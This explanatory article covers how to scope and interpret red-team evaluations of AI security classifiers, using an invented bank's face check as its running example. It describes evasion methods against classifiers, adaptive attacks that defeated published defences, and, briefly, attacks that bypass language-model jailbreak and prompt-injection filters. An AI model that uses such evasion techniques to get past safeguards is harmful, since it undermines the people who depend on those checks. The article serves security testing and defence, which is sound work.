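# Red-team evaluation of AI security classifiers: scope, independence and reporting

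## What is a security classifier, and what does red-teaming add to an accuracy test?

A security classifier is an AI system that sorts inputs into allowed and blocked, or genuine and false, where someone gains from its mistakes. A red-team exercise is a bounded test in which people or programs try, as an attacker would, to make the system fail. Organisations usually have a figure for their classifier's accuracy on past data, but it is a poor guide to how well the classifier holds up against someone trying to beat it.

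Some security classifiers are detection systems, which look for hostile content or behaviour. A phishing filter examines incoming mail, a malware scanner examines files, and an intrusion detector monitors network traffic. Others are authentication systems, which check whether a person is who they claim to be, usually by comparing a face, voice or fingerprint with a stored record. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) treats spam filtering, intrusion detection and biometric authentication as one problem, because in all of them an adversary can deliberately manipulate the input. A spammer who misspells telltale words and an impostor who shows the sensor a fake fingerprint are both attempting evasion, which means getting a hostile input classified as harmless, or an impostor accepted as genuine, when the system is in use.

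### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most security classifiers first compute a score for each input. In a mail filter, the score might run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages that look more like known phishing. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any message that scores above it.

The detection rate is the share of hostile inputs that the system blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or genuine users that it blocks. As Axelsson (1999) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the two rates move together. Both reach 100% if the operator lowers the threshold until the system blocks everything, and both fall to zero if the operator raises the threshold until the system blocks nothing. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

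Even the pair of them can mislead. Suppose a mail filter handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. That comes to 990 hostile messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so the filter blocks 10,980 messages and only 9% of them are hostile. In general, if *p* is the hostile share of all mail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

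hostile share of blocked mail = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Because *p* is so small, the result depends mostly on *f*. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This filter classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%.

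Axelsson worked through a harsher case, a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, of which about 20 are traces of an intrusion. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare attack.

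A system that blocked everyone would pass any red-team exercise that counted only attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software-security community, therefore asks testers to run benign inputs too and check that they don't trigger too many false positives.

### Why accuracy on a test set does not measure security

Developers usually estimate both rates on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. This method assumes that inputs in deployment will follow the same distribution as the examples the developers collected. Biggio and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and argue that an adaptive adversary breaks it. An attacker chooses inputs after the test set has been collected and after seeing how the system responds.

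In the mail example, the 99% detection rate means that the filter catches 99% of attacks like those in the test set. A phisher whose message is blocked can change the wording and try again until one version gets through. If all 1,000 hostile messages tomorrow are copies of that version, the detection rate for the day is zero, even though the filter and its 99% score on the test set haven't changed.

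Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, describe the same problem from the attacker's side. In the early 1970s they took part in a US Air Force study of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Before attacking a Multics machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they debugged their programs on a duplicate machine elsewhere. An intrusion detector at the target would have had only one isolated anomaly to detect, and little time to respond before they erased the evidence. In 2002, they complained that most evaluations of intrusion detectors measured responses to pre-recorded traces. They thought it more relevant to test how a detector coped with a well-prepared, well-funded and ethical professional attacker.

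Biggio and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for classifiers. Nobody can predict the number or kind of attacks that will come, so the evaluator has to simulate them, starting from a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. The simulation covers only the attacks that the evaluator thought of, but this is a smaller limitation than leaving the attacker out.

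A classifier that has been red-teamed still needs a sound test set. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) identifies ten pitfalls that are common in security research and can lead to overestimates of how well systems perform. A later review, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), lists them. The ten include inappropriate threat models and neglect of the base rate, the error that the mail example illustrates. But most of them, including sampling bias and wrong labels, would distort an accuracy figure even if no attacker existed, and red-teaming will not fix them.

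### How red-teaming differs from other tests

People use "red-teaming" loosely for almost any test of an AI system, which does harm when a reader mistakes one kind of result for another. For example, a hypothetical bank opens accounts remotely. Applicants film their faces with a phone, and an authentication system decides whether a live person is present and matches the photograph on an identity document. The bank could commission any of five tests.

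| Test | What happens at the invented bank | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The face check processes a fixed collection of genuine and fake recordings | How its error rates compare with those of other systems on that collection |
| Penetration test | Testers look for ways around the security of the app, servers and network | That a way in exists, or that these testers found none in the time they had |
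| Audit | Reviewers compare the bank's records and practices with stated requirements | Whether the bank did what its rules or the law required |
| Certification test | A recognised body applies a set procedure with a pass mark | That this version met that standard on that date |
| Red-team exercise | Testers imitate fraudsters, with masks, replayed video and other means, and try to open accounts | Whether attackers with this access, skill and time got through, how, and how often |

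The line between a penetration test and a red-team exercise is the hardest to draw. A University at Albany glossary (2019) defines penetration testing as evaluators trying to get around a system's security features by mimicking real attacks. The computer-security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary in order to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. These definitions overlap heavily, but in practice the two exercises often differ in what they target. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a literature review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the pre-engagement planning, scanning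 or vulnerability analysis that are routine in cyber work.

So a penetration test of the invented bank might find an open route into its account database without ever putting a mask in front of the camera, while an AI red team might spend weeks on masks and miss the database. Sinha and colleagues object to both habits, arguing that real attackers attack the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. They want AI red-teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that adopting another field's structure during a period of rapid change would hold the work back. For security classifiers, Sinha and colleagues seem to have the better case, because a fraudster wants the account and will go around the classifier if that is easier.

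Unlike the other tests, certification requires an authority to grant approval. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts a 1967 talk in which Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that the software guarding a shared computer had to be approved by a security officer or, in business, by corporate management. A red-team exercise does not grant this approval, though vendors have been tempted to suggest that it does. According to Karger and Schell, after the Multics study the manufacturer Honeywell issued a press release saying that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security. This was false. A version of Multics with enhanced security did not receive a formal government rating until 1985, eleven years after the study appeared.

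A bad red-team result can weigh against certification. In 1971 and 1972, teams from the US intelligence agencies tested a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system and took control of it from a remote terminal. According to the computing-history site Multicians, the agency never certified the system to hold material at several levels of secrecy.

### Military and computing origins

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises, and describes military red teams that tried to infiltrate their own side's front lines. The practice spread to computing once several users could share one machine.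 In the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to break into early shared systems for the US government. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, an Air Force panel reported in 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get around the controls of existing systems. The NSA set up red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes red-teaming as a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice, and proposes extending it to attacks on machine-learning systems.

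### Red-teaming as a part of software testing

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue that governments and companies should organise AI red-teaming as a form of software testing. They define it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. They place it within TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), NIST's collective name for checking an AI system. Because AI systems are software, they argue, AI TEVV is part of the software TEVV that engineers have practised for more than four decades.

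Spring and Bawa dispute three supposed differences between AI and other software. They argue that other software can also endanger lives, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. Other software also needs testing for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, they argue, because automatic braking in cars has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Their third point is that other software can also behave unpredictably. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of a machine running the popular web server NGINX.

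The reply on unpredictability is the weakest. Spring and Bawa support it with Rice's theorem, which is about properties of programs that no general procedure can decide and has nothing to do with chance. Still, their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the theorem. A bank that already plans its software tests, records versions and retests after changes has no reason to build a separate process for its face check.

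The analogy fits repair less well. Spring and Bawa concede that AI requires some adaptation, and Sinha and colleagues show how much that may involve. A small code change often fixes an ordinary vulnerability, but researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier err, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. If an attack on a classifier fails when retested, that may show only that this version of the attack no longer works.

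The words "third-party" also make the definition narrower than common usage. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* allows a red team to consist of members of the organisation under test, so a reader who sees "red team" in a vendor's announcement can't infer that outsiders did the work.

### What a reader needs to know about a result

Feffer and colleagues' *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions to settle for any red-teaming exercise, including which artifact is under evaluation, which threat model applies and what counts as success. A reader of a security classifier's red-team result needs to know who the testers were, what they tested, how they counted attempts, and which claim the result should support.

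Suppose the invented bank announces that testers made 1,500 attempts on its face check, 150 for each of ten attack types, and that it is satisfied with the outcome. An attack type here is a group of attempts made by the same method or with the same kind of object. The testers may have attacked the whole account-opening process, or only the face-matching model, without the phone camera and the bank's human reviewers. They may have been outsiders, or employees of the company that sells the software. The 150 mask attempts may have involved 150 masks, or one mask used 150 times. The attempts are relevant evidence if the bank claims that this version, at this threshold, resists these ten attack types, but they are not enough to support a claim that fraudsters cannot open accounts, because a fraudster may use a type of attack that was not tested.

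## What should the exercise cover, and what may it leave out?

The scope of a red-team exercise should depend on the claim the organisation wants to make. Suppose the invented bank wants to tell its auditors that fraudsters cannot open accounts in other people's names. To support that claim, testers would have to attack everything between a stolen identity and a working account, including the call centre. A narrower claim, that the current face check rejects people who show a false face to the phone's camera, takes much less work to test but is much less reassuring. The bank can legitimately make either claim, but testing only the face check would not support the broader one.

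CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as the core of the design because it determines which tests are in scope and how to judge the results. In CSET's example of a bank vault, a bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a persuasive impostor gives its team personnel files. Carrying lockpicks may make a tester look suspicious to the employee he is trying to charm. CSET surveyed 23 resources for AI red-teaming and concluded that each tool has a threat model built into its design. A team that picks its tool before defining its threat model has therefore already settled part of its scope, perhaps without noticing.

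### Where the system under test begins and ends

The phone's camera records the applicant, and the bank's app compresses and sends the video. Preprocessing software finds and crops the face. Models then check whether the face is live and matches the identity document, and the system compares their combined score with a threshold to reach a decision. Staff review some applications before the accounts open. Customers who have lost their phones can regain access through a separate account-recovery route. Testers could attack the models alone, everything from the camera to the automated decision, or the whole chain.

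Majumdar and colleagues argue for the widest scope. They separate micro-level red-teaming, which targets the model, from macro-level red-teaming, which covers the system from the first decision to build it until its retirement. They think current AI red-teaming stays mostly at the micro level and misses failures that arise between components. An attacker can manipulate inputs or intercept outputs wherever a model connects to another system. They also want the red team to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, though few buyers of a face check would pay testers to do that. They base their argument on systems theory and experience in cybersecurity, not on an experiment comparing the two levels. They concede that cybersecurity practice may not transfer to AI and that tools for tracing weaknesses across components still need to be developed.

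The case study of Facebook's spam detection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the argument. The system has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer gets little feedback. Someone who beat the deep-learning model in a laboratory would still have to get past every other layer.

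A model-only test can therefore overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because a fraudster who uses the account-recovery route bypasses the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines. For tests of language models, OWASP advises using the same versions and configuration as in production, and sending attacks to the system's interface instead of directly to the model so that the test includes the production filters.

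Testing the model alone is still worthwhile. Testers with full access can calculate which changes to an input would affect the score most, and they can run thousands of trials overnight without making any masks. When an attack works, they know which component failed. A whole-chain test can hide a weak component. Suppose that 40 of 150 masks get past the bank's models and the reviewers catch all 40. The whole-chain test records no successful attacks, and the bank discovers the weakness in its models only after it cuts the review team.

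The two tests measure different things, so a bank that can afford both should probably start with the model and then check which weaknesses survive in the full system. A bank that can afford only one should test the whole chain if its claim is about accounts, or everything from the camera to the automated decision if its claim is about the face check.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

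"Fooling the face check" is too vague a goal to test. A fraudster who wants an account in any name can choose a victim who looks like him, while one who wants to impersonate a particular customer cannot. Apruzzese and colleagues argue more generally that real attackers have broader objectives than evading a model, and that a threat model should describe the system those attackers face.

The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, which are the numbers the model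 learned in training.

Attackers rarely have full knowledge of the classifier, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, deliberately assume that they do. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. Both positions are reasonable, since an exercise with full knowledge tests the worst case, while one with limited knowledge gives a better idea of the attacks the bank will soon face.

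The query budget, the number of times the testers may submit an input and see the answer, should reflect how many tries the real system would allow. A fraudster who knows nothing about the model can still point a phone at a mask and learn something from each answer. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the model's scores from attacks that use only its decisions. If the bank's app displayed a match percentage, the fraudster could keep any change that raised it. An app that shows only "accepted" or "rejected" gives him less information, but recent query-based attacks can still succeed, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

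An attacker can get around even a tight limit on queries by training a substitute model, developing an attack against it, and then trying that attack on the real target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers used a substitute model to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

### Time, money and the habits of real attackers

The number of queries is also a poor measure of the effort and money an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their expertise in the field. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in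 money, and none counted human effort.

A scope statement should therefore limit the testers' hours and spending as well as their queries, and the limits should take into account what a criminal could gain. Suppose that a fraudulent account at the invented bank is worth €2,000 and a flexible mask costs €500. Ignoring his time and the risk of arrest, a fraudster who can use the mask only once needs a success rate above 25% to profit. If ten banks use the same face check and he can try the mask at each of them, he needs a rate above only 2.5%. Testers who could spend only €50 on an object could not buy the mask and would miss a profitable attack.

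Apruzzese and colleagues mainly argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident involving gradients, the calculations that show which small changes to an input most affect the score. They then obtained data from a security company's working phishing-website detector, which passed pages it was uncertain about to human analysts. Most of these pages resembled nothing in the training data. In a set of 100 evasive pages, the attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The paper's slides give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022, while NIST's account of the study gives 4,600.

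The most successful attacks may be missing from this evidence, which matters for scoping. The researchers looked at pages about which the detector was uncertain, and a page that fooled it completely would not have gone to the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful on this point. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides.

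*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders cannot normally query and whose inputs are tightly constrained. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep whichever works best. When setting the scope, whether the attacker gets an answer to each attempt, as the bank's applicants do, matters more than whether he can compute gradients.

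### Which attack classes concern a classifier in use

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI, which includes most security classifiers, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to disrupt the service, make the model give wrong answers or extract private information. The attacker may be able to query the model, or to control its training data, the labels on that data, its source code, the inputs it receives in use or the model itself.

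| Attack class | Stage | What the attacker needs | Bearing on a classifier already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control over an input, often with query access | The main concern, since success lets an attack or an impostor through |
| Energy-latency attack | Use | Query access | Costly inputs slow the service, which matters if the operator lets traffic through unchecked when the classifier is overloaded |
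| Model extraction | Use | Query access | A stolen copy gives the attacker somewhere to rehearse evasion |
| Attacks on data privacy | Use | Query access | They may expose people in the training data, but they do not open an account |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training | Control over some training data and, for a backdoor, over a later input too | A live concern if the operator retrains on data from users |
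| Model poisoning | Training | Control over the model's parameters | A concern for anyone who buys a trained model or accepts updates to it |

An exercise against a classifier in use will usually concentrate on evasion, but it sometimes needs to cover poisoning too. A mail filter that learns from the messages its users report is partly in training every day, and a spammer can open an account and report messages. A bank's face check is less exposed between updates if the supplier issues a new model only once a year, and the bank can address most of the poisoning risk by examining the supplier's process.

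For generative AI, the taxonomy adds attacks that bypass a model's safeguards to misuse it, and prompt injection, which places manipulative instructions in text that a language model processes. A filter on a language model must handle both. An attack succeeds only if its text gets past the filter and still has the intended effect on the model behind it, so a test that checks only the filter's decision may count harmless gibberish as a success.

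The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, omits conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI systems, which it leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A bank that used AI 100-2 as a checklist to set the scope of its exercise would miss the account-recovery route.

### Altering numbers and altering a real object

Many published evasion attacks alter the numbers a model receives, but an attacker usually has to alter the real object those numbers describe, and that object still has to work afterwards. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this difference for software.

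A malware detector first converts a program into a list of numbers, called features. For example, a feature might be 1 if the program can read text messages and 0 if it cannot. Let *z* be the program, φ the conversion, and *x* the list, so that φ(*z*) = *x*. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the detector classify *x* + δ as harmless. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a series of real changes *T* to the program that makes the detector classify φ(*T*(*z*)) as harmless. The attacker usually cannot run φ backwards, so finding the right δ does not show them how to rewrite the program.

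Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that a real object must meet.

- The attacker can make only certain changes. Adding code to a program is often safe, while removing code may break it.
- The object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run a set of tests on both.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
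- The attack must survive preprocessing. One earlier attack on Android malware detectors added entries to an app's list of declared components and permissions, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed them.

Meeting these constraints tends to produce side effects. If η stands for the unplanned changes in the features, then

φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

Suppose a detector adds up weights and blocks any program that scores above 0, and a malicious program scores 3. The attacker calculates that adding a harmless-looking component worth −4 would lower the score to −1. But the component needs an extra permission, worth 0.8, and a software library, worth 0.5, to run, so the real program scores 0.3 and the detector blocks it. With other weights, these side effects could have helped the attacker.

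Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can exist only if a numerical attack exists under the constraints on features. The reverse holds only if the attacker can produce any permitted set of features with real changes. Proving that no numerical attack exists would therefore rule out real attacks on the model tested, but failing to find one in a model-only test would not. If a numerical attack works, someone still has to build the object to show that a real attack is possible.

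Such leads can be serious. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones. They only added code, to avoid damaging the malicious function. The altered apps evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. However, the researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, and they considered only detectors that examine an app's code without running it.

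The gap is narrower for images, because anyone who controls an image file can set each pixel separately. Someone standing in front of a camera can't do that and has to use an object instead. So at the invented bank, much depends on whether the fraudster can change the image file itself or only what the camera sees.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

A presentation attack shows a biometric sensor something false, such as a mask or a replayed video. An injection attack feeds false data into the authentication system behind the sensor. A fraudster can use a deepfake, a synthetic video that imitates a real person, in either attack. They may play it on a tablet in front of a phone's camera, or use software that passes it to a bank's app as though it came from the camera.

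The two routes test different defences. A video played on a tablet may show glare, a visible edge or the pattern of the screen, which a model can learn to detect. An injected video may contain none of these. To stop it, the bank has to establish that the video came from the phone's camera, which depends largely on the app and the device.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing and reporting for presentation attacks, and its series is limited to attacks at the capture device. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. Passing a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 therefore gives a supplier no evidence about injection attacks.

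Fraudsters attack such systems in large numbers. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that verified identities for US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures and videos of other people. In a later case, according to prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Their NIST report does not separate deepfakes shown to a camera from those injected behind it, so a bank cannot use these figures to decide how to divide its testing effort. The cases do suggest that a bank should not exclude methods such as wigs just because they seem crude.

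### A scope statement for the invented bank

The bank settles on the narrower claim and writes the following statement before any testing begins. Every detail in it is invented.

| Item | Term |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Version 4.2 of the face check, at its current threshold, resists false faces shown to the phone's camera |
| System boundary | Phone camera, app, preprocessing, models and automated decision, on one phone model |
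| Threshold | Fixed at a combined score of 0.80, with acceptance at or above it |
| Attacker's goal | To open an account in the name of a particular person |
| Attacker's knowledge | Partial: the supplier's name and public documents, but no access to the model |
| Access | The same app as any applicant, which replies only "accepted" or "rejected" |
| Attack types | (1) flat printed photograph; (2) printed photograph curved to the shape of a face; (3) photograph on a screen; (4) replayed video on a screen; (5) deepfake video on a screen; (6) paper mask; (7) rigid mask; (8) flexible mask; (9) mask covering part of the face; (10) make-up and wig |
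| Attempts | 150 of each type: one object, recording or disguise for each of 15 volunteers, used ten times |
| Query budget | 1,500 submissions, with no unrecorded practice on the live system |
| Time and money | Three testers, six weeks, and up to €500 for each object |
| Success | The check accepts the applicant, and a second tester confirms that it accepted the false face and not the tester's own |
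| Rules of engagement | Testers imitate only volunteers who have consented, leave real customers' data and the bank's servers alone, and destroy the masks afterwards |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends after 1,500 attempts, and pauses if it disrupts real applicants or if the software version changes |

The bank measures the false positive rate in a separate trial, using the same classifier version and threshold as the red-team exercise. Without a fixed threshold, the supplier could tighten the check for the red team and relax it for customers.

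The bank wants to know how often each attack type gets through, so the testers have to continue to 150 attempts, whether the early ones succeed or fail. If the bank only wanted to know whether any mask could get through, they could stop at the first success.

The statement also lists what the bank has left out.

| Exclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Injection attacks | They need different skills and a special test version of the app, which the supplier has not built |
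| Objects designed from the model's own calculations, such as patterned glasses | The supplier refuses access to the model |
| Redesigning an object after seeing the answers | It would turn 150 comparable attempts into a series of different ones, so the bank plans a separate exercise |
| Review by staff | The reviewers could hide the face check's own errors |
| The lock after three failed tries | It would stop the testers almost at once, so the bank switches it off for them |
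| Forged identity documents | A different system checks the documents, and the testers use the volunteers' genuine ones |
| Account recovery | The bank's penetration testers cover it |
| Other phone models | Repeating the exercise on each would cost too much |
| Attacks during training | The bank does not train the model, and asks its auditors to examine the supplier's process |

OWASP advises people testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through other software, to report untested categories of threat explicitly, because gaps in coverage are findings. This is good advice for a face check too. Some of the reasons in the table are better than others. Leaving out staff review makes the test of the face check stricter, and another team has taken on account recovery. The bank leaves out injection attacks because they are inconvenient to test, but that doesn't affect how often fraudsters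 use them.

That exclusion limits the claim severely. Suppose that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts on the bank next year, 600 by presentation and 400 by injection, and that the exercise correctly predicts a 1% success rate for the presentation attacks. About six of those will succeed. The exercise provides no estimate for the other 400, so the total could be anywhere from 6 to 406. In general, if *q* is the share of attempts that use injection, *a* the success rate for presentation attacks and *b* the success rate for injection attacks, then

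overall success rate = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

The exercise estimates only *a*. More presentation attempts would make that estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for *b*. The bank's own customers may also change *q*, since fraudsters who find that masks fail have a reason to try something else.

 A fraudster who already holds an account is a customer too, and can pass on what the app turned away.

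The reported result has to match what the exercise tested. If the check blocks all 150 deepfakes in the exercise, the bank can say that the check blocked deepfake videos played on a screen in front of the camera. It can't claim that the check resists deepfakes in general, because the exercise didn't test an attack in which a fraudster feeds the same video directly into the video stream, bypassing the camera.

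## Do results on known attacks hold against attackers who adapt?

Results on known attacks often don't hold against attackers who adapt. A security classifier can block every attack in a test because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. An adaptive attack is one that testers design for a specific defence and revise when it fails.

Suppose the supplier of the invented bank's face check trained its model on thousands of videos replayed on tablets, until it rejected almost all of them. The model may have learned what a live face looks like, or only what a tablet screen looks like. Testing it on more tablet videos won't show which, since it would reject them in either case. If it learned only to recognize tablet screens, a fraudster who guesses that the screen is giving him away could get past the check by showing the video another way.

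Tests that use strong published attacks have the same weakness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers tuned these attacks against the defences that existed at the time, so the attacks may work badly against a new defence. For example, some defences disrupt the gradients that many attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but altered images that would fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They also warn against testing a model only with the attacks its developers used in training, as the supplier would be doing with its tablet videos.

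*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops that attack but is still not robust.

### How testers adapt an attack

Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and source code for each defence they studied, wrote down reasons it might fail, and built an attack around the most promising reason. They then revised the attack as they learned from its failures.

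One of their targets was a detector for adversarial examples in images. An image classifier gives each possible class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The detector's designers assumed that random noise would barely affect the scores of a genuine image but would upset those of an altered one. Their detector therefore measured how far the chosen class led another class, added noise, and measured again:

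drop in lead = lead before noise − average lead after noise

Suppose the detector rejects any image whose lead drops by more than 3 (the figures in this example are invented). A genuine image's lead might fall from 6 to 5. Some standard attacks push the classifier to extreme confidence in the wrong class, and their lead might fall from 30 to 18. Others stop as soon as the classifier changes its answer, so a little noise changes it back, and their lead might fall from 0.5 to −4. The detector rejects both kinds of attack. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

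Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they needed an altered image with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. They picked a genuine image from another class and changed the attack image until its scores matched those of the genuine one. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks in one configuration and 10% in another. After they revised the attack to allow for the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

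The invented bank can follow the same procedure without seeing inside its face check. Its scope statement left the redesign of objects to a separate exercise, for which the bank now gives the testers three weeks and 300 submissions. Suppose the testers suspect that the check recognises screens rather than live faces. They change only the display and submit a few attempts. If the check starts to accept them, they keep the idea. If it doesn't, they try another explanation. They stop when the 300 submissions run out. If no attempt succeeds, the result shows only that these testers found no way through with the time and submissions they had.

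A failed attack may also mean that the testers made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because someone applied them incorrectly, so they recommend checking the attack itself. Allowing larger changes to the input should raise the success rate, and the attack should work on a similar model without the defence. The bank's equivalent would be to show the masks to the face-matching model with the liveness check switched off, if the supplier agrees. If the matching model doesn't recognise the masks as the volunteers, the testers have learned that their masks are poor, but very little about the liveness check.

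### The evidence from thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from papers recently accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. The designers claimed that their defences worked even against an attacker who knew everything about them, and nearly all had tested them with adaptive attacks. The new attacks weakened all thirteen, by very different amounts. In the examples below, accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still classified correctly, and adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples.

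| Defence | Before the new attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that adds noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Network designed to hide its gradients, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Random masking and reconstruction of the image, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors added to an ordinary classifier | 30% accuracy | 11% |
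| The same kind of detectors used as the classifier | 55% accuracy | 37% |

Tramèr and colleagues had expected the detectors in the last two rows to withstand attack, because their designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' own adaptive attack was partly aimed at fooling detectors that it did not need to fool, which made the defence look stronger than it was. A defence that keeps 37% accuracy under attack still has some value, but a buyer who had relied on the 55% figure would have overestimated it.

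Another of the thirteen took no skill to beat. It used random numbers in each decision and misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. If a face check had a similar fault and accepted a poor mask in 5% of independent tries, a fraudster with *n* tries would get through with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three tries and 51% for fourteen. The invented bank's lock after three failed tries would therefore matter a good deal, but the bank switched it off for its testers.

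Earlier defences had also failed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers evaded ten proposed detection methods in 2017 and then broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both studies and the one from 2020, so the three are hardly independent. But Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed them.

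All thirteen cases assume an attacker with full access to the model, and most of the worked examples involve tiny changes to the pixels of small photographs. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on these defences, so their figures can't predict how often a fraudster wearing a mask will succeed. The cases are better evidence that developers can overestimate their own defences. Competent researchers made this mistake after trying to break what they had built and publishing the results, so a bank has good reason to doubt a supplier who reports that its own staff attacked the product and failed.

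*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass language-model filters that defend against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards).

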